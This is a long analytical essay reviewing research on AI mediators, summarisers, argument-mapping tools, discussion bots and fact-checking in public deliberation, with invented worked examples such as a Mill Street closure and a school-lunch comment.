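The Habermas Machine experiments are now dated. They ran in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. No later study seems to have compared an AI mediator with human mediators on this scale.

The best-known result comes from one experiment with 439 people in 75 groups, where participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of comparisons. In each group, the researchers picked one member at random to be the mediator, trained them to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The others then compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine.

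The machine's 56 to 44 win was clear but narrow, at about five comparisons out of nine. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not establish that the machine would beat professionals like the moderators in Berlin. The experiment also compared only first drafts, because groups could not critique either statement.

Length explains some of the machine's advantage. Its statements averaged 126 words against 105 for the humans, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. They still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions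 fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless list "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages in the one-page summary of their article. They may mean that the machine seemed less partisan than a human mediator, but readers could easily think the raters found its summaries fairer.

Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on critiques, which is good evidence that the critiques themselves helped.

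Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a wider gap meant less division. A group split three to two has a gap of 20 points, and one split four to one has a gap of 60. The gap grew by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups if all had started three to two. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When asked directly, participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30 per cent of rounds and not moving in 60 per cent.

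The researchers tested whether simply learning what others think would have the same effect by having 372 people rate each other's written opinions without any group statement. Agreement did not increase. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes this as a finding about "unmediated discussions", but the participants never had a discussion, so the experiment does not compare the AI with face-to-face conversation. It is also unclear whether the effect is due to AI, because in an exploratory analysis views converged to a similar extent when the human mediator's statement had won.

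Finally, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, which discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Views converged here too. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts. It also had no human mediators, so it did not retest the 56 per cent result, and no independent team seems to have retested it.

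### Finding agreement or finding words for it

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that these experiments cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the LLM found a framing that everyone could accept. For example, a statement that the voting age "deserves careful thought" would win broad support without settling anything.

The results partly address this objection. Outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, so they were not merely vague. Participants also changed their positions on the underlying questions, and merely approving of agreeable wording would have given them no reason to do so. But it is unclear why they changed. They may have weighed the other side's reasons, or deferred to a well-written text presented as the group's view.

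Other critics object to the design itself. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating. He also notes that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design puts too much weight on agreement and limits people to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

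The designers concede some of this. Asked at a public talk whether the machine really helped people deliberate, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative", according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025). On consensus, the designers reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

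Most of these objections lose their force if AI drafts the text after people have argued face to face, as the editorial group did in Berlin, but they become stronger if AI replaces the argument itself. Some researchers would go further still. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but not for participants, who must still read, write and come back, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

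### Whether participants knew who wrote the statements

The 56 per cent result seems to conflict with the German survey, in which people expected less of AI summaries than of human ones. How much they conflict depends on whether participants knew which statement the AI wrote.

Tessler and colleagues write in their general description of the procedure that participants knew an algorithm had generated the group statements. For the comparison with human mediators, they write only that participants saw one statement from the AI and one from a human mediator. It is unclear from the main article whether those two statements were labelled.

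If participants saw no labels, the two studies would be easy to reconcile, because people could prefer the AI's text without knowing its source and still dislike the idea of AI doing the job. If they did see labels, the experiment would challenge the survey more directly, because people would have chosen the AI text knowing what it was. The label might even have made them more likely to choose it. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg made a similar point in a letter to *Science*. They argued that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it objective, and that this impression may rest on a misunderstanding of how it ranks statements and how its designers tuned it.

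In the other experiments, participants endorsed the statements even though they knew an algorithm had produced them. This shows that the label does not stop people who have already agreed to take part from endorsing a good text.

### A test with thousands of comments

Five people can read each other's opinions in a few minutes and hardly need a machine to summarise them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that human mediators can compete with AI at this scale. Online consultations need summaries of hundreds or thousands of comments, and the best evidence at that larger scale is about the simple method.

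*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings from the United States. For each of ten questions, 300 people wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five questions asked people to take a side, for instance on tariffs or refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed their lives. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries, each covering between a handful and several hundred opinions.

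Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with another. They used four criteria:

- Representativeness, or how far the summary reflected the rater's own perspective
- Informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- Neutrality, or whether it presented the issue in a balanced way
- Policy approval, or whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it

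The raters in this part of the study had not written any of the comments behind the summaries, and they did not see those comments. Their ratings of representativeness therefore measure whether a summary happened to cover views like theirs. They could not tell whether a summary had left out a commenter's point or added one that no one had made.

The researchers wanted to test more models than people could rate, so they needed an automatic judge. They tried the common approach of asking an LLM to grade the texts, and the best LLM's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They therefore trained DeliberationJudge, a much smaller language model, on 3,600 of the human judgements. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human judgements it had not seen. It also took only 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most LLMs took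 more than eight.

A correlation of 0.48 is still moderate, probably partly because human raters disagree with each other in ways no judge could predict. For representativeness, the researchers also ranked the five LLMs by human ratings and by DeliberationJudge's scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.60, but with only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six.

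The researchers then had 18 LLMs summarise the original opinions and scored the summaries with DeliberationJudge. GPT-5-mini came first with an average of 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are based on human ratings, not on the percentage of opinions covered. In the training data, a rating of 1 became 0.25 and a rating of 5 became 0.75, so the top score corresponds to roughly 4 out of 5, and the best and worst models were a little over half a point apart on the 1-to-5 scale.

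Scores rose as the LLMs received more comments, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs fail to make use of larger sets, which seems a little harsh. They scored each summary against every comment that went into it, so a summary of 300 comments with the same score as a summary of 100 represents three times as many people equally well. People may also run out of new things to say about tipping after the first hundred comments. The levelling-off would be more worrying if the later comments contained rare but important points, but an average score can't show whether they did.

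### Two ways of being in a minority

To test whether summaries neglect minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the open question about AI. They then identified minorities in two ways.

The researchers first asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who answered yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented these people less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs (roughly two-thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale) and about 0.02 on the AI question (roughly a sixth of a point).

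The other definition covered comments that were unusual in meaning. The researchers used software to turn each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings lay close together, and then to find those with few near neighbours. On tariffs, it picked the most isolated tenth of comments among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents separately. On AI, it did the same within each of eight topics. These unusual comments also fared worse, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten questions, the average gap was about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

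On each question, fewer than a tenth of the people in at least one minority were in both, because the two definitions have little to do with each other. One person wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs and more data was needed, which is a common view, but felt alone in holding it. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs were useful because they restarted conversations about race, but did not feel unusual. People write their opinions without seeing anyone else's, so they have little basis for knowing how rare their own is.

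Both definitions also miss the most familiar kind of minority, the people on the less popular side of a question. The software selected a tenth of each side of the tariff question, however large that side was, so it picked out people who were unusual within their own side. Survey respondents had to compare themselves with the whole country, and most could only guess at the comparison. The study therefore does not show that LLMs underrepresent the less popular side.

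Some of the neglect is also defensible. One unusual comment about AI came from someone who used it for help with brewing kombucha, which a summary for policymakers can leave out. Another person, who felt in a minority, valued AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without judgement. Leaving that out would be a real loss, though many others had mentioned AI as a source of support. The gap in scores does not distinguish between these two omissions.

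DeliberationJudge, the automatic judge, may also account for part of the gap. If it is worse at detecting unusual or hesitant comments in a summary, it will give them low scores even where the summary covers them. The random groups rule out an effect of group size, but not this scoring error. Asking some of these people to rate the summaries would be a good check.

### A mistaken claim about order, and a lack of newer tests

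LLMs sometimes give more weight to what comes first or last in a long text, which would be unfair to people whose comments were in the middle. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested two LLMs on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent link between a comment's position and how well the summary represented it. The introduction lists "order bias" among the findings, but these results do not support that, and the paper later reports no meaningful sensitivity to order.

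Enríquez and colleagues repeat the error, citing the study as evidence that LLM summaries are sensitive to the order of the input. The study is weak evidence against order bias, because it covered only two models and looked only for a trend along the list of comments. Shuffling the same comments and comparing the resulting summaries would be a more thorough test.

The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a similar test of 2026 models. Newer models probably write better summaries, but it is less clear that they treat minorities better. Across all ten questions, the gap for unusual comments varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models, which included both tiny ones and the best then available. If greater ability closed the gap, the strongest models should have had a noticeably smaller one. But a blind spot in the automatic judge would also produce a gap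 this uniform.

*DOCKET* (2026), the most recent related study, compares public comments on proposed US regulations with comments that LLMs wrote. Sixty per cent of the points in the LLMs' comments were procedural, against 16 per cent in the human ones, and only 0.8 per cent of the LLMs' points drew on personal experience. This result does not carry over directly to summarising, because an LLM that summarises is given people's real experiences. But if LLMs also lean towards official language when they summarise, material like the comment about the daughter's class is most at risk of being lost.

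### Why the two studies disagree about minorities

The Habermas Machine appeared to treat minorities well. Tessler and colleagues again turned each text into numbers, this time to place it on a line between "I disagree" and "I agree". They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would match the group statement's position. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first statement appealed mainly to the majority, so the minority objected and the revision moved towards them.

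This is compatible with DeliberationBank's findings because the two studies measured different things. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority was the one or two people out of five who disagreed with the rest, so leaving out one person's view meant ignoring a fifth of the group. In a set of 1,000 comments, an unusual argument may come from a single person, and a readable summary cannot include every such argument.

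The measures also differ. A statement's position on the line between agreeing and disagreeing does not show people's reasons. The statement "Most of us want free school lunches, but some worry about the cost" might sit at exactly the right point on the line and still omit the shame of applying for a subsidy, the example of Sweden and everything else that people wrote. DeliberationBank's scores for individual comments could reflect some of these omissions.

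The procedures may matter most. The Habermas Machine uses predictions of each member's reaction to draft a statement and then invites objections, whereas nobody can object to a one-pass summary before it is finished. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that the objections helped. An organiser could add a round of critiques to the simple method too, but no one seems to have tested whether this would close the gap in large consultations.

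Neither study shows that AI treats minority views worse than people do. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the Habermas Machine and the human mediators in how much they included the minority's view, and DeliberationBank contains no human summaries to compare with. A human editor reading 1,000 comments to a deadline would probably miss some unusual ones too.

Opinion can still shift towards one side even when the statements treat both sides fairly on average. In the main experiments, the majority side gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because more of the statements favoured it. A small minority has more people to win over than to lose, so it is a little surprising that minorities grew less often, but people often move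 towards a group for reasons unrelated to the text.

### Why a popular summary can leave someone out

High average ratings mostly reflect the people whose views a summary covers well. Suppose four members of a group rate a statement 5 out of 5, and the fifth, whose view is missing, rates it 1. The average is 4.2, higher than for a statement that all five rate 4. In a group of 1,000, a summary could leave out the views of 20 people and the average would barely change.

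People whose views a summary covers well usually can't tell when someone else's are missing. Members of a Habermas Machine group see the group statements but not each other's opinions, and DeliberationBank's raters saw only the summaries. They could judge whether a text was clear, sounded balanced and included their own view, but they couldn't judge whether it was fair to the others without reading what the others wrote, which a summary is meant to save them from doing.

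Larger groups make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues worry that machine-written statements meant to win endorsement from thousands of people would be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether they rested on opinions the machine had made up. They propose working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. An advantage of this design is that participants could check the statement from their own table.

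But the layers could also hide a minority. If 100 of the 1,000 people shared an objection, chance might spread them evenly, one to a table. If each table's statement then left out its lone dissenter's view, the objection would disappear in the first round. If the same 100 people had sat together at ten tables, they would have written ten of the statements. Dissenters could try to prevent this in the critique round, but each would have to object alone, without knowing about the other 99.

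Another solution is to quote participants instead of rewriting what they said. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for choosing a few of the participants' own comments to stand for the rest. One rule it discusses is that each chosen comment should represent about the same number of people, so if ten comments are chosen for 1,000 participants, each should represent about 100. Using people's own words avoids misquotation, and a group of 100 with a shared objection has a good claim to a place, but a group of 30 has a much weaker claim, however strong its argument.

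## How AI maps and surfaces arguments, and how participants respond

A summary can easily leave out an argument made by 30 people out of 1,000. An argument map includes each distinct argument once, however many people made it. Software can now draw much of the map using argument mining, which extracts arguments from ordinary text. AI can also surface arguments without a map, by raising a point nobody has made or by showing people a comment from the other side. Most experiments with real participants test these simpler uses.

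### From six comments to a map

Suppose a council proposes to close Mill Street, its main shopping street, to cars on Saturdays. Six residents comment (the street and the comments are invented):

1. My kids can't cross safely on Saturdays. Close it.
2. Too much traffic for children to cross. I'm in favour.
3. The shops will lose customers who drive in.
4. Northgate closed its high street and the shops there took more money.
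5. I use a wheelchair and need someone to drop me at the pharmacy door.
6. I have to drive because there's no bus on Saturdays. Run one and I'd be fine with this.

*ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests for LLMs, describes the traditional sequence of steps. The software first splits the text into argumentative units. The last comment contains two, the complaint about the missing bus and the suggestion to run one. The software then labels each unit's role, such as claim or premise, links related units, and labels each link as support or opposition.

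Mapping a public discussion requires two further steps. One is merging duplicates, such as the two comments about children crossing. Large consultations produce many duplicates because people who face hundreds of posts tend to add their own idea without noticing the others, according to a survey of the field by Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*. The other is attaching each claim to the issue it concerns, which is trivial with one proposal but harder with the transcript of a meeting that covered both parking and bins.

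A good map of the six comments might look like this:

- Proposal: close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays
  - For: children can't cross safely (comments 1 and 2)
  - Against: shops will lose customers who drive in (comment 3)
    - Reply: shops in Northgate took more money (comment 4)
  - Against: a wheelchair user needs to reach the pharmacy door by car (comment 5)
  - Against: some people have to drive because there is no bus (comment 6)
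    - Reply: run a Saturday bus (comment 6)

Two of the three objections have replies, but nobody has replied to the wheelchair user, so a moderator can see at once what the group should discuss next.

### What one wrong merger or link can do

Software that compares meanings might well merge the wheelchair user's objection with the complaint about the bus, since both people need a car. The merged claim would be "Some people can only reach the shops by car", and the reply would be to run a bus. Every objection would then have a reply, so the group would seem to have solved its problems, even though the bus wouldn't take the wheelchair user to the pharmacy door.

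A wrong link can have the opposite effect. The point about Northgate answers the worry about lost customers, but if the software attaches it directly to the proposal as a reason in favour, which is not an absurd reading, the worry will look unanswered.

Ranking the arguments can magnify such errors. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, propose scoring each argument by how well it withstands the objections in the map. If every link has full strength, the score under their default settings is

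score = (1 + 0.6 × total score of its defenders) / (1 + total score of its opponents)

An argument's opponents are the arguments that directly oppose it, and its defenders are the arguments that oppose those opponents. An argument without opponents scores 1. In the correct map, the worries about customers and the bus each have one opponent and score 0.5, while the wheelchair user's objection scores 1. The scores of the proposal's opponents therefore total 2. The scores of its defenders, the Northgate example and the suggested bus, also total 2. The proposal scores (1 + 1.2) / (1 + 2), or 0.73.

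After the wrong merger, the opponents total only 1, and the proposal scores 2.2 / 2, or 1.10. It rises from below the wheelchair user's objection to the top of the ranking, although nobody has changed their mind. With the wrong link instead, the proposal's score falls to 0.46, because the worry about customers regains its full strength and the proposal loses a defender.

Asking an LLM to rank the arguments directly avoids the formula, but the ranking then depends on which LLM is used. Misra and colleagues had six LLMs rank whole debates of 20 to 40 arguments. Any two LLMs agreed on the order of only about two-thirds of the pairs of arguments, compared with half expected by chance. Agreement rose to about four-fifths when the LLMs judged only how strongly one argument opposed another and the formula produced the ranking. This makes the ranking more reproducible but not necessarily more accurate,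 since the LLMs could make the same mistakes. LLMs also wrote the test arguments, which are probably tidier than residents' comments.

The scores did not correlate with people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were. Misra and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how well an argument survives the objections in the map, rather than how true or persuasive it is. But participants who see a ranked list will probably take it as a list of the best arguments. An argument that everyone ignored because it was silly would keep its full score of 1, the same score as the wheelchair user's argument.

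### How accurately software finds claims and links

Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the software finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. Four works give a fair picture of the range:

- *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) had three mid-sized LLMs vote on which sentences in research papers made claims.
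- *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one claim supported another, attacked it or had nothing to do with it.
- *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (2026) used an older model to link the claims in student essays.
- *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) linked claims in the abstracts of medical trials.

| Task | Texts | Model | F1 |
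|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences that make claims | Research papers | Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, by majority vote | 0.86 |
| Label pairs of claims as support, attack or unrelated | Argumentative MicroTexts | GPT-4.1 | 0.81 |
| Link claims to the essay's main claim | Student essays (AAEC) | FLAN T5-XXL | 0.57 |
| Find which claims are linked | Medical abstracts (AbstRCT) | LLM-based system | 0.52 |
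| Find the links and label their type | Medical abstracts (AbstRCT) | LLM-based system | 0.46 |

Software is clearly better at finding claims than at finding the links between them. The 0.81 for labelling pairs came from an easier task than drawing a map, because the models received the claims already cut out of the text and only about 40 per cent of the pairs were unrelated. In a real map, nearly all pairs are unrelated. If 100 claims each attach to one other claim or to the proposal, there are at most 100 correct links among about 5,000 possible pairs. Software that wrongly linked 5 per cent of the unrelated pairs would add about 245 false links. A system can avoid most of these by allowing each claim only one parent, but it still has to choose the right parent.

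The medical scores are also generous because they leave out mistakes in marking where a claim begins and ends, which *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* identifies as the main bottleneck. The system still beat the previous best score for finding links by about 12 points.

In the essays, a larger version of the same model raised the score for links to the main claim from 0.45 to 0.57. These links often run between paragraphs, so the improvement matters for transcripts, where the answer to an objection may come 20 minutes later. Newer and larger models would probably do better still. But none of the four works used a transcript of a deliberation, where people interrupt one another and refer back to earlier remarks with phrases like "what she said".

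Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people about the right map rather than error. In the study of research papers, human annotators agreed only moderately on how to break a claim into its subject, predicate and object. Qwen, the best of the three LLMs at this, matched the reference answers fairly well on subjects (0.79) but much less well on objects (0.55). In the Mill Street example, one reader might treat the Saturday bus as a reply to an objection, another as a condition for supporting the closure, and a third as a separate proposal. All three readings are reasonable, but a test that accepts only one answer would count two of them as mistakes.

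*Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that LLMs annotate argument structure about as well as people do, but do worse on several other measures when they have to judge a whole discussion. Participants may also find it hard to challenge a link in an argument map because, as *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) points out, tracing why a fine-tuned model assigned a particular relation is difficult. They can still compare the link with what people wrote if the map shows the original words.

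### BCause, a map that people and AI build together

BCause, an online discussion platform from the Open University in the United Kingdom, keeps people involved in the mapping. Its maps have three levels: issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for and against each position. In an online discussion, participants map their own contributions by choosing where to put them as they write.

AI does more of the work when organisers import a meeting. In the process that *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes, a small language model marks the issues, positions and arguments in the transcript. A human curator corrects the proposed structure, then checks that each new contribution joins the right thread before it appears online.

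Other software groups similar arguments, and an LLM gives each group a title and turns its main points into a policy recommendation. Each recommendation links back to the relevant passages in the transcript. Viewers can divide the discussion into two to eight groups, so they can check whether two arguments stay together when there are more groups.

The moderator's choices shape the map before the AI processes any text. In *BCause*, the moderator sets how many positions the software extracts for each issue (3 to 10), how many arguments it extracts for each position (1 to 4), and the balance between supporting and opposing arguments (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025). The Mill Street proposal already has four arguments directly beneath it, the maximum. A fifth, such as noise from diverted traffic, would displace one of them, and participants who saw only the finished map would have no reason to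 suspect that an argument was missing.

Anastasiou and De Liddo write that human checking ensures the accuracy of imported content, but they leave statistical tests of that accuracy to future work. They also worry about overloading moderators. Both the missing tests and the workload matter, because a tired moderator with 300 proposed links may approve most of them without reading them.

### Correct, helpful, and recognisable

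Participants can judge whether a map is correct, meaning that its claims and links match what people meant, whether it helps them follow the discussion or contribute to it, and whether their own point is recognisably there. These judgements may differ. Most residents might find the wrongly merged map of Mill Street clear and useful, while the wheelchair user cannot find their point about the pharmacy door.

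The main experiment on BCause measured helpfulness. For an earlier paper, also called *BCause*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) recruited 216 people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into groups of 18. Each group used one of four versions of the platform:

- A plain chat in the style of WhatsApp, with "like" and "thank you" buttons
- A discussion arranged into positions and arguments, with the same buttons
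- The arranged discussion with a slider for agreement and cards that asked people to reflect on a position, for example on how trustworthy its information was
- All of these features of the arranged discussion, plus direct replies

Participants then answered 11 questions on engagement, such as whether they felt involved, and 9 on making sense of the debate, such as whether they could find structure in the information. Anastasiou and De Liddo report that the argument structure and the prompts to reflect produced better social interaction, less polarisation and a more cohesive discussion than the chat did.

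This is some evidence that maps help, but with only three groups per version, one lively or quarrelsome group could sway the result. It is not evidence about AI mapping, because participants placed their own posts and so were likely to know where their points were. People lose that advantage when software maps a transcript.

BCause has since had real users, including at a workshop on sustainable food systems, but De Liddo and colleagues give no figures on how participants rated the AI-assisted maps. Anastasiou, De Moor and colleagues describe how hard it is to turn a tool that individuals can use into one that is useful to a community.

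### A bot that raises missing arguments

ArgumentBot has to recognise which arguments people have already made, though it doesn't draw a map of them. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested it in discussions of whether healthcare should use AI. They first asked 66 European experts from politics, academia and civil society for their views and compiled a list of arguments from the answers. An LLM compared the conversation with this list two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute group chat. Each time, it picked a missing argument at random, and the bot posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation.

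The researchers ran two experiments with adults in the United Kingdom, one in July 2024 with 1,786 people and one in December with 2,611. Participants chatted in groups of four or five. Some groups had no bot, and the others had a bot with a randomly chosen name. The table shows how many distinct arguments the average group made, not counting the bot's posts.

| Name of the bot | July | December |
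|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups moderated by the bot made 10 per cent more distinct arguments in July and 13 per cent more in December. Groups with the AI moderator made 8 per cent more. The versions that looked like ordinary participants were less reliable. Neither had a significant effect in December when the researchers counted arguments per person.

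The gain of one or two arguments is smaller than it sounds, because the bot put three arguments into each discussion and some people probably just repeated them. In one chat, the bot mentioned that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms. One participant agreed, and another then asked about unemployment among nurses, which the bot may or may not have prompted.

The method of counting may also favour the bot. GPT-4o matched people's comments to the list of arguments, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels for 80 per cent of 100 sampled comments. The bot's wording came from the same list, so GPT-4o may have matched comments to arguments more easily when participants borrowed the bot's wording.

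With every version of the bot, participants reported meeting more points they hadn't considered. But in December they rated the discussion 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations less representative when the bot had a moderator or AI label. They also felt that people had less equal opportunity to contribute, although each person's share of the comments had not changed.

The representativeness rating roughly measures whether people found their own point in the discussion. It averages three questions, on whether participants' own views were well represented, whether they could express themselves freely, and whether the discussion included the perspectives of marginalised groups. Vuk and colleagues report only the average, so it is unclear which answer fell. They suggest that the bot distracted people in a very short discussion, often with unrelated arguments. Its list also left out fringe opinions,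 so people who held them may have felt even more alone.

Disclosing that the bot was AI made no significant difference to any of the main results. The moderator labelled as AI and the unlabelled one lowered ratings of representativeness by almost exactly the same amount, so people seem to have disliked the interruptions whether or not the bot was declared to be AI. The labelled moderator's effect on the range of arguments was about a third smaller than the unlabelled one's, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that gap was due to chance.

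Vuk and colleagues contrast this with the AI penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found in their survey. The contrast is informative but limited, because everyone in these chats had already agreed to take part. Participants may also have guessed that the plain "Alex" was a bot, since it joined at fixed times and always opened with the same words. If many did, they learned little from the AI label.

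### Recommending comments from the other side

A platform can also surface arguments that participants have already written. In *Supporting Online Discussions* (2025), Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues tested this on adhocracy+, an open-source participation platform. In July 2024, 1,356 people in Germany took part in a simulated citizens' assembly. Over ten days, they discussed online in small groups whether to legalise active euthanasia and whether to further restrict alcohol sales.

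In some groups, participants first stated their position. Software classified each comment as for or against the proposal, and a pop-up window showed participants a comment from the other side with an invitation to reply. Other groups saw randomly chosen comments, and a control group saw no recommendations. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Average | Opposing comment, chosen by AI | Random comment | No recommendation |
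|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per person | 12.7 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Diversity of opinions | 6.03 | 5.89 | 5.74 |
| Responding to one another | 5.64 | 5.41 | 4.97 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 5.98 | 5.89 | 5.63 |

People wrote about 40 per cent more comments when the platform recommended something to reply to, and they thought participants responded to one another more. When AI chose the recommendations, they also perceived more diversity and were more satisfied than the control group. They did not feel that the pop-up recommendations restricted their freedom. But the AI's recommendations did not do significantly better than random ones on any of these measures, so most of the benefit probably came from the invitation to reply.

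One likely reason is that the AI only slightly changed what people saw. In an evenly split discussion, a random comment comes from the other side half the time. The software was right about 74 per cent of the time on its test data, so it would have raised the share of opposing comments only from about 50 to 74 per cent. Behrendt and colleagues mention that some differences between AI and random selection become significant in a more targeted analysis, but they had no advance hypotheses to justify that analysis.

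Their other tool gave each comment a quality score and highlighted the top three. The score was a weighted sum of 20 features, such as whether the writer justified an opinion or used sarcasm. Highlighting had no significant effect on how much people wrote, how satisfied they were, or how civil and rational they found the discussion.

The experiment measured helpfulness through behaviour and ratings, but it did not measure whether participants thought the software had understood their comments. If the test accuracy carried over, the software misread about a quarter of them and would have shown some comments supporting euthanasia to other supporters as the opposing view. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond when they know AI is involved, because both groups gave similar ratings when asked how far AI had supported the process. Participants with AI recommendations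 averaged 4.3 out of 7, and the control group, which had no AI support, averaged 3.8.

None of these experiments asked participants to check a map that AI had made from their own words, so we cannot tell from them whether the Germans who expected less of AI argument mapping would change their minds after using it. This would be fairly easy to test on a platform like BCause, which already links its claims to the original passages. The platform could show each participant the claim that now represents their comment and ask whether that is what they meant, which is how the wheelchair user on Mill Street would have caught the wrong merger immediately.

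## How AI checks facts in a discussion, and whom people believe

The map of the Mill Street debate links the Northgate example to the worry about lost customers, but it does not show whether takings at Northgate's shops rose. Someone has to look that up, and if they fell, the example no longer answers the worry.

Researchers usually split fact-checking into three stages: spotting a claim worth checking, testing it against evidence, and reaching a verdict. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls these detection, verification and determination. In a live discussion, a facilitator must also decide when to tell the group.

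### Taking one comment apart

Suppose someone in a city's consultation on school lunches writes this (the comment and all the figures below are invented):

> Half the poor children in this city go without a school lunch because their parents are ashamed to apply. It's a disgrace.

The comment contains a statistic (half), a cause (shame) and a value judgement (a disgrace). Evidence can test the first two. It is also relevant to the third, since some people would be less outraged if the number were tiny, but it cannot settle the judgement.

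The statistic's terms must be clear before anyone can search for evidence. "Poor" could mean entitled to a subsidised lunch or living below the poverty line, and a child who goes without a school lunch may eat nothing or may bring a sandwich. An AI facilitator could ask the writer what they meant, which takes a minute and avoids refuting a claim they didn't intend. If it can't ask, it should state which reading it chose.

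Suppose the AI takes the comment to be about children who are entitled to the subsidised lunch but don't get it. City records show that 1,400 of the 4,000 entitled children, or 35 per cent, do not receive it. In a survey of families who had not applied, 30 per cent mentioned embarrassment and 45 per cent had not known they could apply.

The records contradict the figure of "half", and the survey weakens the claim about shame. If the survey results apply to all 1,400 children, embarrassment played a part for about 420 of them, or roughly one in ten entitled children. That estimate may be too low, because people who are too embarrassed to apply may also be too embarrassed to say so in a survey.

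Replying only "false" would be right about the number but would mislead the group. Some people would conclude that shame is not a problem, and others that the facilitator had ruled on whether the situation was a disgrace. A better reply would be: "City records suggest that about a third of entitled children don't receive the lunch, not half. Some parents mention embarrassment, but more did not know they could apply. Whether this is acceptable is for you to judge." If the records and the survey were attached, the person who wrote the comment could see whether the AI had misread the comment or used a poor source, and these errors need different corrections.

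The choice of what to check can be unfair even when every verdict is right. Software that finds checkable data claims looks for numbers, comparisons and trends. If opponents of free lunches argue from the budget and supporters argue from personal experience, the software will check the opponents far more often, even though supporters may be wrong just as often.

### When to interrupt

Under the plan for the Berlin nutrition assembly, fact-checkers would look things up when a group asked. An AI facilitator could do the same, or it could monitor the whole discussion and step in unasked. It could also message the writer privately or save its corrections for a break.

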